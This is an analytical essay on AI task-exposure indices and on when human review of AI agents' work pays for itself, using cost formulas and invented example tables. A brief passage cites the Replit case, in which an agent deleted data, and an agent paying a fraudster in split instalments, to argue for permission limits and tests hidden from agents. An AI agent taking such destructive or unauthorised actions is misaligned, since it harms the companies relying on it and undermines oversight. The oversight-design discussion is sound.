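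The law limits unsupervised work more directly. A few acts, such as sworn testimony, require a person by definition, and many others require a licence. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that statutes restrict the use of AI in 8% of US working time and that professional standards restrict it in another 11.5%. These figures are too low for unsupervised work, because the researchers aimed to count rules that stop a licensed professional from using AI as an aid. The rules may let a doctor read a scan with AI's help but not let an agent diagnose the patient alone.

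Legal limits are a poor guide to how difficult a task is. A motion for more time is mostly a standard form, but a lawyer has to file it. When Utah waived its prescription rules for Doctronic, the AI's abilities did not change.

### Can one score combine these features?

Researchers often reduce a task to a single exposure score, an estimate of how much AI could affect it. In the best-known scores, from 2023, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as fully exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes a worker, and as half exposed if that saving would need additional software.

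Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga argue that exposure scores mix three separate barriers: how much thinking a task takes, what physical abilities it needs, and which rules restrict it. Sorting recycling by hand takes little thought but would need a very dexterous robot, while drafting a legal brief takes a lot of thought and no robot. The barriers also fall at different speeds. They think mixing the barriers is the main reason exposure indices disagree.

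The researchers had AI models grade 23,850 pieces of O\*NET tasks on a separate scale for each barrier, then checked which scales predicted the 2023 label "no exposure". The physical scale alone was right 81% of the time. Their figures imply that about 44% of the pieces had this label, so always guessing "exposed" would have been right 56% of the time. Adding the other two scales didn't improve the prediction. This counts against their argument, because if the 2023 label had mixed all three barriers, the thinking and rules scales should have helped.

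The barriers are also related, as physical work needs judgement or expertise less often than digital work. In these results, 65% of purely digital work, measured by working time, needs judgement or expertise, compared with 20% of work that involves handling objects.

Other studies give the argument mixed support:

- *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared 11 exposure indices across 207 occupations. One common dimension explained 62% of the variation, so the indices agree more than the argument suggests. A second dimension brought the total to 77%, but it separated helping workers from replacing them, which isn't one of the three barriers.
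- *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) is negatively correlated with several older indices, which does suggest that indices with similar names measure different things.
- Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three AI models apply the same definitions to the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement fell as low as 57%. Mixed barriers can't explain this, since the definitions never changed.
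- Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found that their largest difference from the 2023 scores was over time savings that depend on software connections nobody has built yet. If these count as half exposed, one version of their index has fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores. If they count for nothing, it has more.

The last result is the best support for separating the parts of a score, because a single number depends on a choice that no data can settle, without showing it. But the result also suggests that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's set of barriers is incomplete. Connecting an agent to a company's accounts gets the lowest rating on their physical scale because the work is purely digital, even if it takes a year. A single score does lose information, as they say, but they haven't shown that this causes most of the disagreement.

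Their headline result is that 40.2% of US working time goes to work where AI could halve the time a person needs and faces no physical or regulatory barrier. That person is still there to check the work, so the figure also isn't an estimate of what agents could do unsupervised.

They tried a fourth scale, for the consequences of failure, but dropped it, partly because it mixed how likely a failure is with how bad it would be, and partly because the effort of checking seemed to matter more for how quickly people adopt AI. For decisions about supervision, these are reasons to measure the likelihood of failure, its severity and the effort of checking separately.

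### When review pays

Let p be the chance that the agent makes an error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, d the share of errors that review catches, and c the cost of a review. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it pays when:

p × d × L > c

The figures below are invented.

| | Certificate renewal | Schema migration | Reply to a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 2% | 2% | 10% |
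| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | $500 | $200,000 | $400 |
| Share of errors that review catches (d) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cost of a review (c) | $15 | $300 | $15 |
| Average loss prevented (p × d × L) | $9 | $3,600 | $12 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes | No |

The agent is equally reliable at renewing certificates and migrating databases, but the company should review only the migrations.

The agent makes five times as many errors on the complaints, but reviewing its replies still isn't worthwhile, because a supervisor who reads a polite and confident reply can rarely tell that it promises something the company doesn't offer.

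### Agent or person?

If review doesn't pay, it doesn't follow that the agent should do the task. The company also has to compare the agent with a person. Suppose the agent costs $1 for a renewal or a reply and $20 for a migration. A person's time costs $20 for the renewal, $800 for the migration and $12 for the reply, and the person's error rates are 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Adding the average loss from uncaught errors gives the full cost of each option, leaving out the cost of fixing the errors that review catches:

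| | Certificate renewal | Schema migration | Reply to a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | **$11** | $4,020 | $41 |
| Agent with review | $17 | **$720** | $44 |
| Person alone | $22.50 | $2,800 | **$20** |
| Person with review | $35.25 | $1,300 | $32.60 |

For the complaints, skipping review saves $3 a reply, but using the agent at all wastes $21. A manager who considered only whether to review the agent's replies would miss the larger loss from using it. For certificates, the comparison should also include a fixed script, which could be cheaper than either the agent or the engineer.

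*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) develops a more general model, in which a worker chooses how thoroughly to check the AI's work and redoes the task after finding an error. Small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly change the best choice. The best choice also changes here if reviewers are worse than the table assumes. If d is 0.28, the first-round rate for silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, reviewing the agent's migration still saves money, but the total cost rises from $720 to $3,200. Having a person do the migration and a colleague review it equally badly would cost $2,540, so the company should take the migration back from the agent.

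### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, which mislead when a single loss could be fatal. A 1-in-100,000 chance of destroying a $50 million company adds only $500 to the average cost of a migration, but the owners can't spread that loss over 100,000 migrations. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety scores from their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would otherwise look very good.

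The rule also treats each error as separate, but copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a company has 5,000 certificates to renew. If failures are independent, about 100 renewals fail, and the company loses $50,000. If all the copies share one flaw, there might be a 2% chance that every renewal fails, at a cost of $2.5 million. The average loss is still $50,000, but reviewing one renewal for $15 before starting the rest would now prevent about $45,000 of it, even though the rule, applied to each certificate separately, would not justify reviewing any.

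In practice nobody knows p exactly. An agent that handles fifty renewals without a failure could still have an error rate of about 6%, and at that rate a $15 review would be worthwhile because it would prevent an average loss of $27. Migrations are much harder to judge. Review is worth its cost unless the error rate is below 0.17%, and a company would need about 1,800 migrations without an error to be confident of that. Few companies run that many, so for work with very high stakes, a good record is seldom long enough to justify removing review.

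A short trial is especially weak evidence, because agents are inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Across two years of new models, reliability improved much less than accuracy. *HAIF* (2026), a set of proposed rules for teams that include AI, recommends recording error rates, review times and how often reviewers accept wrong work. A team that did this would be able to estimate p, c and d within a few months, but it would still have to work out L.

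Finally, L may include only the company's own loss. If an agent wrongly refuses a loan, the lender might lose $200 in profit while the applicant loses a house. With a 2% error rate and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, review saves the lender an average of $3.60 per decision, so the lender would skip any review that costs more. Making the lender liable for the applicant's loss would increase the amount it saves through review.

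### Making a task fitter

A company can change a task. The schema migration needed review because an uncaught error cost $200,000, mostly from deleting the original data.

**Keeping a way to undo errors.** Suppose the script splits each address into four new columns but keeps the old column for 30 days, and an error then costs only $5,000 to repair. Review would cost $300 to prevent an average loss of $90, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Using the agent alone would cost $120 per migration, far less than any option in the table. This works only if somebody notices errors within the 30 days. If one error in ten went unnoticed and still cost $200,000, the average error would cost $24,500, and review would be worthwhile again.

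Automatic tests make it more likely that somebody notices an error. One useful test uses the round-trip idea from the document experiment: a program joins the four new columns back together and compares the result with the original address. It would find missing or altered text in all 10,000 addresses at almost no cost. It would not detect "The Old Mill" in the street column, because the rejoined address would still match the original. A second test could flag any street that isn't in an official list. The company should also keep some tests hidden from the agent, as Vaid recommends.

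**Splitting the task.** If the tests flag 40 addresses out of 10,000, a person could deal with those while the agent handles the rest, which is much less work than reviewing everything. The best place to split a task is often just before the irreversible step. An agent can draft 50 emails to suppliers unsupervised if a person decides which ones to send. Splitting can also separate different kinds of work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example of diagnosing and repairing a heating system, where the diagnosis is mostly reasoning but the repair is physical work.

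**Limiting permissions.** The Replit case shows that blocking an agent's account from deleting anything is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to. The migration agent needs permission to add columns but not to remove them, since somebody else can remove the old one after 30 days. *It's time to be right* recommends fixed rules of this kind for the tools an agent can use. However, an invoice agent that can pay up to $500 at a time without approval could still pay a fraudster $2,000 in four instalments, so it also needs a limit on the total it can pay each supplier.

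These changes cost money, so they are most worthwhile for tasks that a company repeats often. A software firm that migrates a customer's database every week can justify spending $5,000 on tests, but a shop that migrates its database once in ten years should pay $300 for a review instead.

The company also needs a way to take tasks back from the agent. *HAIF* recommends that a team be able to return any task to a person without friction or stigma. That gets harder with time, because people forget how to do work they no longer practise. After two years of letting an agent write every migration, a company might find that none of its engineers can judge whether a script is safe to run. Eisele advises people to keep learning alongside the agent so that they can still question what it does.
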